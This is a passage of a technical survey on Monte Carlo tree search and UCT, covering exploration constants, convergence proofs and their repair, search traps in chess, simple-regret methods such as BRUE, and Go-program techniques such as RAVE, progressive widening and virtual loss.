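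| Move | Visits | Average | Score with √(2 ln t / s) | Score with 0.5·√(ln t / s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 0.60 | 1.029 | 0.752 |
| Second | 30 | 0.55 | 1.104 | 0.746 |
| Third | 20 | 0.50 | 1.179 | 0.740 |

UCB1 selects the third move, which has the worst average, because its bonus of 0.679 is much larger than the first move's 0.429. If the third move's average stays at 0.50, it gets six simulations in a row before the second move overtakes it. With the smaller bonus, the program selects the first move. Both rules use the same information and differ only in how much weight they give exploration, so the constant has a large effect on the shape of the tree. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still lists UCT among the most popular selection rules and treats the constant as a parameter to tune.

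The constant must also match the scale of the results. UCB1 assumes results between 0 and 1. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, as in the standard loop, the range is twice as wide, so the bonus must double. If the same three moves had averages of 60, 55 and 50 points and the program kept UCB1's bonus, it would almost stop exploring. With the first move's average steady at 60, the program would run more than 10^160 simulations before trying the second move again.

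Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn (2025), in *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies*, tested how much this matters on 17 single-player planning problems and 11 two-player games. They replaced the fixed constant with twice the standard deviation of all the action values in the tree, which adjusts to the scale. This performed 40% better on average than the best single constant used across all the problems. When they tuned the constant separately for each problem, the advantage shrank to about 4%. A fixed constant is therefore a much smaller handicap for a program that plays one game with wins and losses.

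### Ten simulations on a small tree

In a small example of the rule, Black chooses A or B, White replies, and the game ends. After A, White can reply a1, which loses for White, or a2, which wins. After B, White can reply b1, which draws, or b2, which loses for White. With best play, A is worth 0 to Black and B is worth 0.5, counting a draw as half a win. The bonus is 0.5·√(ln t / s), and the program tries untried moves in alphabetical order. In the first two simulations, A and B are new to the tree, so random playouts pick White's replies, which happen to be a1 and then b1.

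| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Moves | Result for Black | Visits and average of A | Visits and average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | A, a1 | 1 | 1, 1.00 | – |
| 2 | – | untried | B, b1 | 0.5 | 1, 1.00 | 1, 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 0.92 | A, a1 | 1 | 2, 1.00 | 1, 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 1.02 | A, a2 | 0 | 3, 0.67 | 1, 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.09 | B, b1 | 0.5 | 3, 0.67 | 2, 0.50 |
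| 6 | 1.03 | 0.95 | A, a2 | 0 | 4, 0.50 | 2, 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.97 | B, b2 | 1 | 4, 0.50 | 3, 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 1.07 | B, b1 | 0.5 | 4, 0.50 | 4, 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.99 | B, b1 | 0.5 | 4, 0.50 | 5, 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | B, b1 | 0.5 | 4, 0.50 | 6, 0.58 |

A wins its first two simulations and looks like the better move. In the fourth simulation, White tries a2 for the first time and wins. In the fifth, A still has the higher average, but B has had only one visit, so the search picks B because of its larger bonus. When the search returns to A in the sixth, White chooses between a1, with an average of 0 for White, and a2, with an average of 1. The bonuses are equal, so White plays a2 again and wins. A's four results are 1, 1, 0 and 0, a drift that the theory of fixed payouts does not account for.

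From the seventh simulation on, the search keeps choosing B, and White settles on b1, the better reply. Meanwhile, A's bonus grows until the search tries A again in the twelfth simulation, which White wins with a2. A has had about 8 visits after 100 simulations and about 12 after 1,000, so B's share of visits rises from 60% to 92% and then almost 99%. B's average falls toward its true value of 0.5. With UCB1's larger bonus, the search would also settle on B, but A would get nearly 50 of the first 1,000 visits.

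### Random game trees

Kocsis and Szepesvári first tested UCT on P-games, artificial two-player games on random trees. Every move has a hidden random value, between 0 and 127 for one player and between −127 and 0 for the other. At the end of the game, the sign of the sum of the values along the path decides the winner. This imitates games such as Go, in which a count over the whole board decides the result. The trees are small enough for a program to compute the correct first move.

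They compared UCT with alpha-beta, with plain Monte Carlo search, which samples all moves equally, and with Monte Carlo search that backs up minimax values instead of averages. One set of trees had 2 moves per position and a depth of 20, which makes about a million leaves. The other had 8 moves and a depth of 8, or about 17 million leaves. For each setting they generated 200 trees, ran each program 200 times on every tree and counted how often it chose a wrong move after a given number of simulations. For alpha-beta they counted the leaves it had scored, and assumed a random choice if it had not finished. (Letting it play the best-looking move so far made no difference.)

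UCT's error rate fell to zero after about as many simulations as the number of leaves alpha-beta had to examine, and UCT could be faster if a small error rate was acceptable. Plain Monte Carlo levelled off at a substantial error rate, as expected of a method that values moves against random replies. The minimax version made even more errors than plain Monte Carlo within the budgets tested, although it would eventually find the right move.

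In a second experiment, Kocsis and Szepesvári measured how many simulations UCT needed as the trees grew. They varied the depth from 4 to 20 with two moves per position, and the number of moves from 2 to 8 at a depth of 8. The number of simulations grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves and D the depth. Alpha-beta search grows at the same rate when it examines moves in the best order. The deepest trees had 2^20 leaves, and B^(D/2) for them is 2^10, or 1,024, though the actual number of simulations was a multiple of 1,024.

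Matching alpha-beta here was a good result for a method that decides by averages, and UCT could also give a useful answer before the search was complete. But alpha-beta had no evaluation function in this comparison to let it stop early, which is the source of its strength in chess. P-games resemble Go in this respect. The experiment also counted leaves and simulations rather than computing time.

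The bonus in these tests was not the one in the paper's analysis. Values settle faster when moves have no random outcomes, so Kocsis and Szepesvári made the bonus depend on depth:

(ln t / s)^((D + d)/(2D + d)),

where d is the depth of the node and D is now the estimated number of moves left in the game. At the root of a game of 20 moves, the exponent is 1/2, which gives √(ln t / s), already smaller than UCB1's bonus by a factor of √2. Halfway down it is 2/3, and one move from the end it is about 0.95. For a move with 20 of its node's 100 visits, the bonus is 0.48 at the root, 0.38 halfway down and 0.25 near the end, compared with 0.68 under UCB1 at any depth. The search therefore explored less than the analysed version would have, especially deep in the tree, and the B^(D/2) growth is evidence about this variant only.

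### The sailing problem

The second test had one decision-maker and involved chance. A sailing boat has to cross a grid and reach its destination at the lowest cost while the wind shifts at random. At each step it can move to seven of the eight neighbouring squares, because it cannot sail straight into the wind. A step costs between 1 and 8.6, depending on its direction relative to the wind. With eight wind directions and three values for the boat's tack, a 40×40 grid has 38,400 states.

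Kocsis and Szepesvári compared UCT with two earlier methods. ARTDP improves a table of state values as it simulates trips, and PG-ID, by Laurent Péret and Frédérick Garcia, runs sampled searches to increasing depths. Péret and Garcia had found that looking further ahead on this problem could make decisions worse if the search sampled all actions equally, which made the problem a good test of selective sampling. Kocsis and Szepesvári counted how many simulator calls each method needed to bring the average extra cost of its chosen action below 0.1 over 1,000 random states.

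On grids from 2×2 to 40×40, UCT needed significantly fewer samples than either rival and could solve much larger problems. However, to score the states where simulations stopped, Kocsis and Szepesvári computed the exact optimal values in advance and changed each by a random amount of up to 10%. A real planning problem would not come with such an accurate evaluation function. ARTDP started from the same values, so its comparison with UCT was not obviously unfair. Kocsis and Szepesvári also tried Boltzmann exploration, a common alternative that chooses actions at random with probabilities that favour high averages, and found it significantly weaker than upper confidence bounds.

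Here too they adjusted the bonus, multiplying it by 10. They wrote that the multiplier should be an upper bound on the total reward, but crossing a 40×40 grid takes at least 39 steps and has a total cost of at least 39, so 10 was too small on the larger grids. Their theory also did not cover shortest-path problems of this kind. Neither experiment therefore tested the version of UCT covered by the paper's main theorem, which states that the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root goes to zero. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, 2019) describes the proof of that theorem as incomplete.

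## What UCT guarantees and where it fails

Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem covers problems that last a fixed number of steps, D, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because the total reward can reach D, the UCB1 bonus has to be D times as large. According to the theorem, after n simulations the expected average at the root is within a constant times (log n)/n of the value of the best action. The chance of picking a wrong action at the root also falls to zero, at least as fast as some negative power of n.

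UCT's convergence theorem is only a long-run guarantee, because its bound on the chance of a wrong choice can shrink very slowly. Kocsis and Szepesvári bound this chance by a constant times n^(−(ρ/2)(Δ/36)²), where n is the number of simulations, Δ is the gap between the two best actions, and ρ is a positive constant they leave unspecified. With ρ = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the exponent is about −0.000035, so halving the bound takes 2^28,800 times as many simulations.

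### The induction and its gap

The proof works upward from the end of the game. One move from the end, each move's results are independent draws with a fixed average, so the UCB1 analysis applies unchanged. One level higher, the average drifts as the search proceeds. Kocsis and Szepesvári require a move's expected average to converge. They also require that the probability of its observed average differing from the expected one by more than a bonus of order √(ln t/s) be at most t^(−4), as in the UCB1 proof. Here t is the number of visits to the node and s is the number of visits to the move.

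If both conditions hold for every move at a node, UCB1 picks inferior moves only O(log n) times there, and the node's average approaches the best move's value. To repeat the argument one level up, the proof must show that this average meets the same two conditions. The second condition is the problem, because very bad results, though rare, are much more likely from a bandit algorithm than from independent draws.

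Suppose a gambler uses the bonus 0.5·√(ln t/s) on two machines that pay 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.6, and the better machine pays nothing every time it is tried. If the other machine's average stays at 0.6, the gambler tries the better one only 7 times in the first 10,000 plays and 10 times in the first million. The probability of 7 failures in a row is one in 10 million, and of 10 in a row, one in 10 billion, so a hundred times as many plays makes this outcome only a thousand times less likely. An exponential bound of the form used in the 2006 proof would put its probability at a million plays near 10^−241.

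Jean-Yves Audibert and colleagues showed in 2009 that the regret of UCB rules has polynomial tails even when payouts never drift. Shah, Qiaomin Xie and Zhi Xu traced the error to a longer 2006 report by Kocsis and Szepesvári, where a key lemma requires a kind of independence that results inside a tree do not have. *POLY-HOOT*, a 2020 paper on planning with continuous actions, also calls the 2006 assumption unrealistic. The error leaves the original theorem unproved but does not refute it.

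### A polynomial bonus

Shah and colleagues repaired the argument by assuming less and exploring more. They suppose that after s visits the total of a move's results is off by more than z√s with a probability of at most β/z^ξ, for some constants β and ξ. To make an error as rare as t^(−α), set β/z^ξ equal to t^(−α), solve for z and divide by √s, which turns the error in the total into an error in the average. The bonus is then

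β^(1/ξ) × t^(α/ξ) / √s.

With α = ξ/4, this becomes a constant times t^(1/4)/√s. The node's own total again has errors of order √n with polynomial tails, so the induction can continue up to the root.

For a move with 20 visits, UCB1's bonus is 0.68 after 100 visits to the node and 1.18 after a million. The polynomial bonus, without its constant, rises from 0.71 to 7.07. This makes the search return to neglected moves much sooner, but its value estimates are less accurate. A move that is worse than the best one by Δ gets roughly √n/Δ² visits instead of a multiple of log n, so it lowers the node's average by about 1/(Δ√n). The repaired theorem therefore gives an error of O(1/√n) at the root. Ignoring constants, that is 0.001 at a million simulations, compared with about 0.000014 for log n/n.

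The constants are large. The exponent ξ drops to ξ/4 − 1 with each level up the tree and must exceed 8 at the top, so a tree ten levels deep needs an exponent of about 2.4 million at the bottom. With independent payouts between 0 and 1, the exponent can be any size, but Hoeffding's inequality then puts a factor of about 470 in front of t^(1/4)/√s. With this bonus, a program would sample its moves almost evenly for any practical length of time.

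Chang (2024), who also co-authored the 2002 sampling algorithm that preceded Crazy Stone, called the 1/√n rate "dispiriting" in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*. He pointed out that plain UCB1 achieves log n/n if each machine stands for a complete policy. But UCB1 has to try every machine once, and with two actions, ten states and five steps there are 2^50 policies, or about 10^15, so the algorithm is useless despite its faster rate.

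Shah and colleagues assumed that an action always leads to the same next state. Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud (2013), in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration*, had already proved convergence for random transitions and infinitely many actions, also with a polynomial bonus. Their search starts with one action at each node and adds others as visits accumulate. After n simulations, the value of the most visited action at the root is within O(n^(−1/(10d))) of the best, where d is the depth of the tree. For d = 10, halving this bound takes 2^100 times as many simulations. With the constants in the proof, the root gets its second action only after 2^97 visits.

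*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) builds on the analysis by Shah and colleagues and a later one by Cömer and colleagues (2025). Its method also handles random transitions, but it penalises variable outcomes instead of only minimising the average cost. It keeps the t^(1/4)/√s bonus and the 1/√n rate, multiplied by e^(2βR), where R bounds the costs and β here sets the aversion to risk. At βR = 5, this factor is about 22,000.

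### A branch that stays hidden

All these rates are asymptotic. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a tree on which they apply only after an enormous number of playouts. A single player moves along a path of D positions and can stop or go on at each one. Stopping at the first position gives a reward of (D − 1)/D, stopping at the next gives (D − 2)/D, and so on down to 0 at the last. Going on at the last position gives 1, the highest reward in the tree. The search tries stopping first at every new position, so it can't find this reward early through a lucky playout.

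With D = 4, the player gets 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 for stopping and 1 for going all the way. The table shows how many visits each position needs before a simulation through it first reaches the reward of 1.

| Position | Pay for stopping | Visits with bonus √(2 ln t/s) | Visits with bonus 0.5·√(ln t/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 0.25 | 4 | 6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 10 | 54 |
| Root | 0.75 | 36 | about 14.4 million |

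With the smaller bonus, the average reward for going on from the root is at most 0.5 until a simulation finds the prize, because the search mostly stops at the second position. Stopping at the root is worth 0.75. The bonus must make up the difference, but it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of simulations. The search must visit the second position 54 times to find the prize, and the wait for each visit is longer than the last. Finding the prize raises the average for going on only from 0.47 to 0.48.

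UCB1's full bonus works for four positions but not for twenty. Just before the search finds the prize, stopping always looks at least 1/D better than going on. So if a position needs m visits, the one above it needs at least 2m, and also at least e^(m/(2D²)). For D = 20, doubling from the bottom gives 8,192 visits for the position seven moves below the root. Above that, the exponential bound is larger, and it gives 28,000 visits at six moves below the root, more than 10^15 at five and more than e^(10^12) at four.

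Coquelin and Munos describe the total as D − 1 nested exponentials. This slightly overstates the tower's height, since the lowest levels only double, but it makes no practical difference at this depth. With the bonus √(√t/s) = t^(1/4)/√s, they put the growth at exp(exp(D)), which is much better but still hopeless in deep trees. In the repaired theorem, a small constant therefore risks such waits, while a large one makes the search sample almost evenly.

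Coquelin and Munos's safe version of UCT makes the second choice. It multiplies the bonus by a factor that, at the root, grows as (1 + √2)^D and is about 77 million when D = 20. With high probability the regret then stays below a multiple of (1 + √2)^D × √n, up to a logarithmic factor, but the search can no longer drop an obviously bad branch quickly. To avoid this problem, they also proposed an algorithm for trees in which neighbouring leaves have similar values. In such trees, a few samples give a good deal of information about a whole branch, so the search can safely cut it. Their bad example for UCT violates this assumption because the best leaf is next to the worst.

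### Search traps in chess

Similar positions occur naturally in chess, where a few exact moves can reverse the result that most continuations lead to. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman called a move a search trap if it gives the opponent a short forced win. A minimax search can detect a trap of level k by searching k + 1 moves deep, counting both players' moves.

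They looked for traps in 200 grandmaster games and in 200 artificial games, in which a third of the moves were random and the rest came from GNU Chess. After 47 moves, counting both players' moves, about 12% of the grandmaster positions and as many as 15% of the artificial ones contained at least one trap of level 5 or less for the player to move. Chess has many traps because the game depends on a single piece, the king, and can end abruptly in an otherwise balanced position. In Go the result depends on territory over the whole board, so one line of play rarely ends dozens of moves before another. Go does have local tactics such as ladders, and Crazy Stone had lost many games because of them, but losing a group does not usually end the game.

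Ramanujan and colleagues then gave UCT as many nodes as minimax needed to find the trap. The table shows UCT's values for one position at each level, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The correct value of every trap move is −1.

| Level of trap | UCT's best move | Minimax's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
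| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap last each time, but at levels 5 and 7 the margins were 0.01 or less. Four positions is a small sample. In the more telling test, they started UCT from the position after the trap move, so that every simulation had to examine it. At level 3 the value soon dropped to −1. At level 5 it stayed above −0.15 even with ten times as many nodes as minimax had used. At level 7 UCT found the forced win in some runs, after about five times minimax's effort, and missed it in others.

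Averaging hides the loss until the search has refuted nearly all of the trapped player's replies. There may be 30 of them, all losing, and each refutation may depend on one precise follow-up. When the search refutes one reply, that reply's average falls and the selection rule moves on to another it has not yet refuted, so the position keeps looking playable. Meanwhile, UCT follows the lines that still look good far beyond the point where the game should be over. With a level-7 trap on the board, it spent nearly 95% of its time more than seven moves deep, and some simulations reached a depth of twenty.

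Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that "soft traps", which lose material rather than the game, do even more harm because they would be harder for UCT to distinguish from good moves. They suggested this was a major reason minimax programs dominated chess. Their result concerns UCT without a trained evaluation; AlphaZero later played chess at the highest level using a tree search guided by a neural network.

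### A good final choice or a cheap search

Coulom's objection that bandit rules limit the wrong losses can now be stated precisely. A search should minimise simple regret, the expected loss from playing the move finally chosen, assuming perfect play afterwards. UCB1 instead limits cumulative regret, the total loss over all trials.

Keeping cumulative regret low during the plays conflicts with keeping simple regret low in the final choice. Take two machines that pay 1 with probability 0.53 and 0.50, and 10,000 plays. Playing each 5,000 times gives a cumulative regret of 150, and the worse machine ends up with the higher average about 0.13% of the time. UCB1 would play the worse machine roughly 2,800 times, which lowers cumulative regret to about 85, but the uneven counts raise the chance of a wrong final choice to about 0.35%. In 2011, Sébastien Bubeck, Rémi Munos and Gilles Stoltz proved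 for bandits in general that equal sampling reduces simple regret exponentially fast, while UCB1 reduces it only polynomially.

Sampling all actions equally throughout a tree would bring back the error of flat playouts. Feldman and Domshlak (2014), in *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes*, explain this by the two purposes of sampling at every node below the root, which are to estimate the node's value for its parent and to find the best action. UCT uses one rule for both, although an accurate estimate requires choosing the best action nearly always and finding that action requires trying all of them often.

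Their algorithm BRUE, short for Best Recommendation with Uniform Exploration, splits the jobs between two parts of a simulation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

- Pick a switching depth, going through all depths in turn from the deepest up.
- Choose actions uniformly at random down to that depth.
- From there to the end, always take the action with the best average so far.
- Use the result to update only the last random action, and nothing above it.

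Each average therefore reflects one action followed by the best play known at the time, without the random choices that came before that action. Older results still come from worse play than newer ones, so a variant called BRUE(α) averages only the most recent fraction α of the results.

Feldman and Domshlak proved that BRUE's simple regret falls exponentially with the number of simulations n, as e^(−bn), after a start-up period that is exponential in the number of steps rather than a tower of exponentials. But b is very small. In a 32-leaf tree with two actions, five steps, no chance events and a gap of 0.1, their formula gives b ≈ 5 × 10^−16, so it takes about 2 × 10^15 simulations for the bound to shrink by a factor of e. They acknowledge that the analysis is loose, and the case for using BRUE in practice has to be based on experiments.

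In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman (2013) argued that programmers had adopted UCT largely because others had, and that added game knowledge contributed more to successful programs than the UCB1 rule did. On the sailing problem, without the near-perfect evaluation function used in the 2006 test, BRUE soon overtook UCT, although UCT sometimes found a reasonable action earlier. A modified version, BRUE_IC, was better from the start. It scores a leaf by random play and expands it only after the leaf passes a test, because a quick rough estimate can be more useful than a slow accurate one. BRUE_IC also came first on all five problems they took from a 2011 planning competition, with five seconds per decision. Flat Monte Carlo scored about the same as UCT on those problems, so UCT's tree helped little in the time allowed.

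This evidence includes no two-player game, so it doesn't fully support their conclusion that UCT is "highly unlikely to be the best fit". The conclusion is most convincing at the root, because the averages lower in the tree still benefit from low cumulative regret. In 2012, David Tolpin and Solomon Shimony had proposed a compromise that explores more evenly at the root and uses UCT below it. Some later programs use sequential halving at the root, repeatedly dropping the worse half of the moves.

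Theorists have simplified the problem by fixing the tree in advance and asking how to divide samples among its leaves. In *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) ask only whether the root's value reaches a given threshold, and allow a wrong answer with probability δ. A simple rule then gives the best division of samples. To show that a position's value reaches the threshold, the player to move needs only one good move, so all samples go to the move that is easiest to confirm. Confirming that move requires checking every reply, so its samples are spread over the replies, with more for those whose values are close to the threshold.

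Suppose the threshold is a 50% chance of winning. Move A wins 70% of the playouts after the first reply and 60% after the second, and move B wins 80% and 30%. B falls below the threshold after its second reply, so the ideal plan takes no samples from B and gives 20% of them to A's first reply and 80% to its second. For δ = 0.05, the theoretical minimum is about 185 playouts. These percentages are not known beforehand, so the algorithm of Nameki and colleagues estimates them as it runs, always sampling the leaf that is furthest behind its estimated share. The number of samples approaches the minimum as δ shrinks, and a slightly modified version finds a good next move. However, the algorithm never grows the tree, and selective tree growth is what made MCTS useful in Go.

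### Budgets of a few thousand simulations

A program with 5,000 simulations and 361 legal moves can give each move about 14 simulations. With 14 visits, UCB1's bonus is 1.10, more than the entire range of results between 0 and 1. At that point the search barely favors good moves, and it would need far more simulations for the log n/n or 1/√n rates to be informative. Practical programs use a much smaller constant, which concentrates the search early but gives up the exploration that the proofs depend on. Whether this helps depends on how often good moves look bad at first, which the theorems don't establish for any particular game.

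The error bound of Shah and colleagues also depends on the accuracy of the leaf evaluations. Its second term is γ^H × ε, where γ is the discount on future rewards, H is the depth of the tree and ε is the largest error in evaluating a leaf. More simulations do not reduce this term. With a discount of 1% per move and a tree ten moves deep, 90% of the leaf error remains in the bound, and most board games have no discount. A tree of a few thousand nodes ends long before the game does, so a more accurate leaf evaluation can improve a program with such a tree more than a faster rate of convergence would.

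## Go programs between MoGo and AlphaGo, 2007 to 2015

In November 2007 Coulom rated a plain UCT program at about 10 kyu on the 9×9 board but only about 30 kyu, a beginner's rank, on 19×19. The larger board offered too many moves, so the search tree stayed too shallow. Crazy Stone reached 2 kyu on 19×19 using move patterns learned from human games. Its rival MoGo, written by Yizao Wang and Sylvain Gelly, was the first Go program to use UCT and also reached 2 kyu on 19×19. Both programs drew more information from each simulation and used their simulations on fewer moves.

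### Playouts that answer the last move

MoGo's playouts follow four rules, in order of priority. After each move by the opponent, the program does the first of these that it can:

1. If the opponent's move put some of its stones in atari, it plays a random move that saves them.
2. It plays on one of the eight points around the opponent's move, if the point matches a 3×3 pattern for a common local move, such as a cut between two groups.
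3. It captures something.
4. It plays a random move.

Wang and Gelly tested these rules on the 9×9 board, with 70,000 simulations per move, in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*. MoGo won 80% of its games against GNU Go with the rules and 41% with almost purely random playouts. When Wang and Gelly used the same patterns to find good moves all over the board, the evaluations became less accurate, so the gain came mainly from answering locally. Local answers probably helped because purely random players, like Gobble's, often ignore threats.

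Wang and Gelly also changed how the search handles untried moves. UCB1 tries every move once before repeating any, so on an empty 19×19 board it can't return to a good move until it has tried all 361. MoGo instead gives each untried move a fixed score, called the first-play urgency. With a score of 1, it usually returns to a move that has won every playout so far before it tries new ones. MoGo won 45% of its games with this setting, 37.5% with a score of 1.4 and 36% with 0.8, but the standard errors of 2 to 5 points make the size of the gain uncertain.

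### RAVE

A thousand simulations from an empty 19×19 board give each possible first move fewer than three visits on average. But in each simulation, Black eventually plays on almost half of the points. If it makes little difference whether Black takes a point now or later, one simulation provides evidence about well over a hundred moves.

Gobble had used this idea, all moves as first, without a tree. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, describe how MoGo applied it at every node, under the name rapid action value estimation (RAVE). The RAVE average Q̃ of a move covers all simulations through the node in which the same player made that move at any later time, in the tree or in the playout. The program combines it with the ordinary average Q:

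value = (1 − β) × Q + β × Q̃, with β = √(k / (3N + k)).

Here N is the number of visits to the node, and k is the number of visits at which both averages get equal weight. With k = 1,000, β is 0.88 after 100 visits, 0.5 after 1,000 and 0.18 after 10,000. The quick but biased average guides the early search, and the ordinary average gradually replaces it.

In this example, Black is choosing among three moves. Move A takes a large open area and is good at any time. Move B is mediocre. Move C rescues a group, but only if Black plays it at once.

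| Simulation | Black's first move | Black's later move | Result for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | 1 |
| 3 | B | C | 0 |
| 4 | C | A | 1 |
| 5 | B | A | 1 |
| 6 | B | C | 0 |

These six simulations give the following averages, combined with k = 1,000:

| Move | Ordinary average | RAVE average | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.74 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
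| C | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 | 0.26 |

A lost its only direct simulation, so its ordinary average is the worst of the three. RAVE adds three games in which Black played A later and won, and the search correctly prefers A to B. But RAVE also ranks C last, because Black lost all three games in which C came too late. If A goes on to win 60% of its simulations and the RAVE averages do not change, a search without an exploration bonus returns to C only after about 1,350 simulations. If C had lost its one direct simulation, the search would never return to it.

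*Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, shows a position in which the program Fuego missed White's only winning move because the move's RAVE average was too low. The average was low because, in many playouts, the move came after another stone that turned it into a blunder.

On average, RAVE helped far more than it hurt. With 3,000 simulations per move on 9×9, it raised MoGo's winning rate against GNU Go from 24% to between 50% and 60%, depending on k. Setting k to 1,000 or more worked best.

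Gelly and Silver later derived a weight from the errors of the two averages. Suppose a move has n direct simulations and ñ RAVE simulations, and the RAVE average is off by a bias b. In an even position the variances are about 1/(4n) and 1/(4ñ). If the two averages are independent, the expected squared error of the mixture is

(1 − β)² / (4n) + β² × (1/(4ñ) + b²),

which is smallest at

β = ñ / (n + ñ + 4nñb²).

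For b = 0.1, n = 10 and ñ = 500, β is 0.70. Even with unlimited RAVE data, β falls to one half once the move has 25 direct simulations, because more RAVE data does not remove the bias. The two averages are not really independent, since both use the same simulations, but the new weight still gained MoGo 80 Elo on 9×9 and over 100 on 19×19. It would not have helped move C, however. The weight depends on visits to the move itself, so a move that is rarely tried still relies on its RAVE average.

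With RAVE, MoGo played best with no exploration bonus. RAVE also updates a move's estimated value when the move is played later in a simulation, so the search has less need to try moves just to learn about them. Gelly and Silver could test this thoroughly only up to tens of thousands of simulations per move, and they expected exploration to matter again with millions.

### Learned patterns and progressive widening

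MoGo used handmade patterns. In *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, Coulom instead learned patterns from 652 games by strong players on KGS. He treated each move played as the winner of a contest against all the other legal moves, and each move as a team of features, such as the shape of the surrounding stones, the distance to the previous move and whether it saves stones from capture. Each feature has a strength γ, and a move's strength is the product of its features' strengths. The probability that a move is played is its strength divided by the total strength of all legal moves.

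In Coulom's example, a move saves stones from a new atari (γ = 11.37), is on the second line from the edge (1.49), is close to the last two moves (2.84 and 3.08) and lies in disputed territory (1.41). The move's strength is the product of these values, about 209. If the other 240 legal moves had an average strength of 1, the model would give this move a probability of 209/449, or 47%.

The model's first choice matched the human move 34.9% of the time. A program that always played that choice was still "terribly weak", in Coulom's words, because the model selects natural-looking moves without checking whether they work. Crazy Stone used a fast version of the model to choose moves in playouts and the full version to decide which moves to consider in the tree.

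This second use is progressive widening. At first the search considers only the move with the highest probability. It adds the second after 40 simulations and the third after another 56, and each later interval is 1.4 times as long as the one before. A node therefore considers 8 moves after 1,000 simulations and 14 after 10,000. Every move would eventually be considered, but the search adds the 50th only after about 1.4 billion simulations, so in practice it can't find a good move that the patterns rank low. Chaslot and colleagues independently invented the same method and called it progressive unpruning.

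Coulom measured both uses in matches against GNU Go:

| Board | Minutes per game | No patterns | Patterns in playouts | Patterns in playouts and widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 1.5 | 38.2% | 68.2% | 90.6% |
| 19×19 | 32 | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 19×19 | 128 | – | – | 57.1% |

On 19×19, Crazy Stone lost all 192 games with better playouts alone. It began to win only when the search also considered fewer moves.

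### Knowledge in new nodes

A program can also start each new node with imaginary simulations based on prior knowledge, whose influence fades as real results accumulate. If the program estimates a move's value at 0.7 and trusts that estimate as much as 50 simulations, the move starts with 35 wins in 50 visits. Ten straight losses would lower its average only to 0.58, but 200 real simulations with a 40% winning rate would lower it to 0.46.

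Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, tried several sources for these starting values. The best was an evaluation function that the program RLGO had learned by self-play from small patterns of stones. It worked best with a weight of 50 simulations and raised MoGo's winning rate from 60% to 69%. With 3,000 simulations per move on 9×9, the whole sequence of improvements was:

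| Version of MoGo | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|
| UCT with random playouts | 2% |
| With MoGo's playout rules | 24% |
| With RAVE as well | 60% |
| With learned starting values as well | 69% |

The last step is the least secure because, according to Couëtoux and colleagues, nobody reproduced the results with learned values, and MoGo's developers later removed those values. The 2007 release used handmade starting values instead. Later versions also took starting values from expert games, by counting how often players chose the centre point of a pattern when the pattern appeared.

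### Parallel search and virtual loss

More processors allow more simulations, but each simulation should use the results of earlier ones. In *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Chaslot, Winands and van den Herik compared three ways of dividing simulations among processors. Leaf parallelisation runs several playouts from the same new leaf, which makes that leaf's value more accurate but doesn't deepen the tree. In root parallelisation, each processor builds its own tree, and the program adds up the results for the root moves at the end. The processors hardly need to communicate, but they repeat much of each other's work. In tree parallelisation, all the processors work on one shared tree.

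Processors that start together on a shared tree read the same statistics and tend to follow the same path. To prevent this, each processor immediately records a "virtual loss" for every move it passes through, and replaces it with the real result when the playout ends. Suppose move A has 12 wins in 20 visits and move B has 11 in 20, and the program uses no exploration bonus. The first processor chooses A, whose average falls from 0.60 to 0.57. The second also chooses A, lowering its average to 0.545. B now leads with 0.55, so the third processor searches B, whereas without virtual losses all three would have searched A.

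In 13×13 tests with the program Mango, root parallelisation did best under some settings. It works well on a few processors, but Winands and colleagues later noted that it gains little from more. Wang and Gelly improved MoGo by about 100 Elo by running its search on four processors with a shared tree. Separate machines cannot share memory quickly enough for this, so MoGo's cluster version ran one search per machine and exchanged statistics for the most-visited nodes about three times a second.

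Parallel search is usually weaker than the same number of simulations run one after another, because a simulation can't use the results of others that are still running. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* points out that if all simulations ran at once, the program would build no tree and the method would be flat Monte Carlo. The benefit of virtual loss depends on the program and the problem. *An Analysis of Virtual Loss in Parallel MCTS* found that it worsened the performance of a parallel UCT search on a problem from high-energy physics.

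### From 2 kyu to 6 dan

In 2007 MoGo won the 19×19 tournament at the Computer Olympiad, and Crazy Stone beat the commercial program KCC Igo 15–4. The strongest programs without MCTS had reached about 6 kyu on KGS. Zen, which combined RAVE with detailed Go knowledge, became the first program to hold a dan rank there on the full board. It reached 4 dan by 2011 and 6 dan by 2013.

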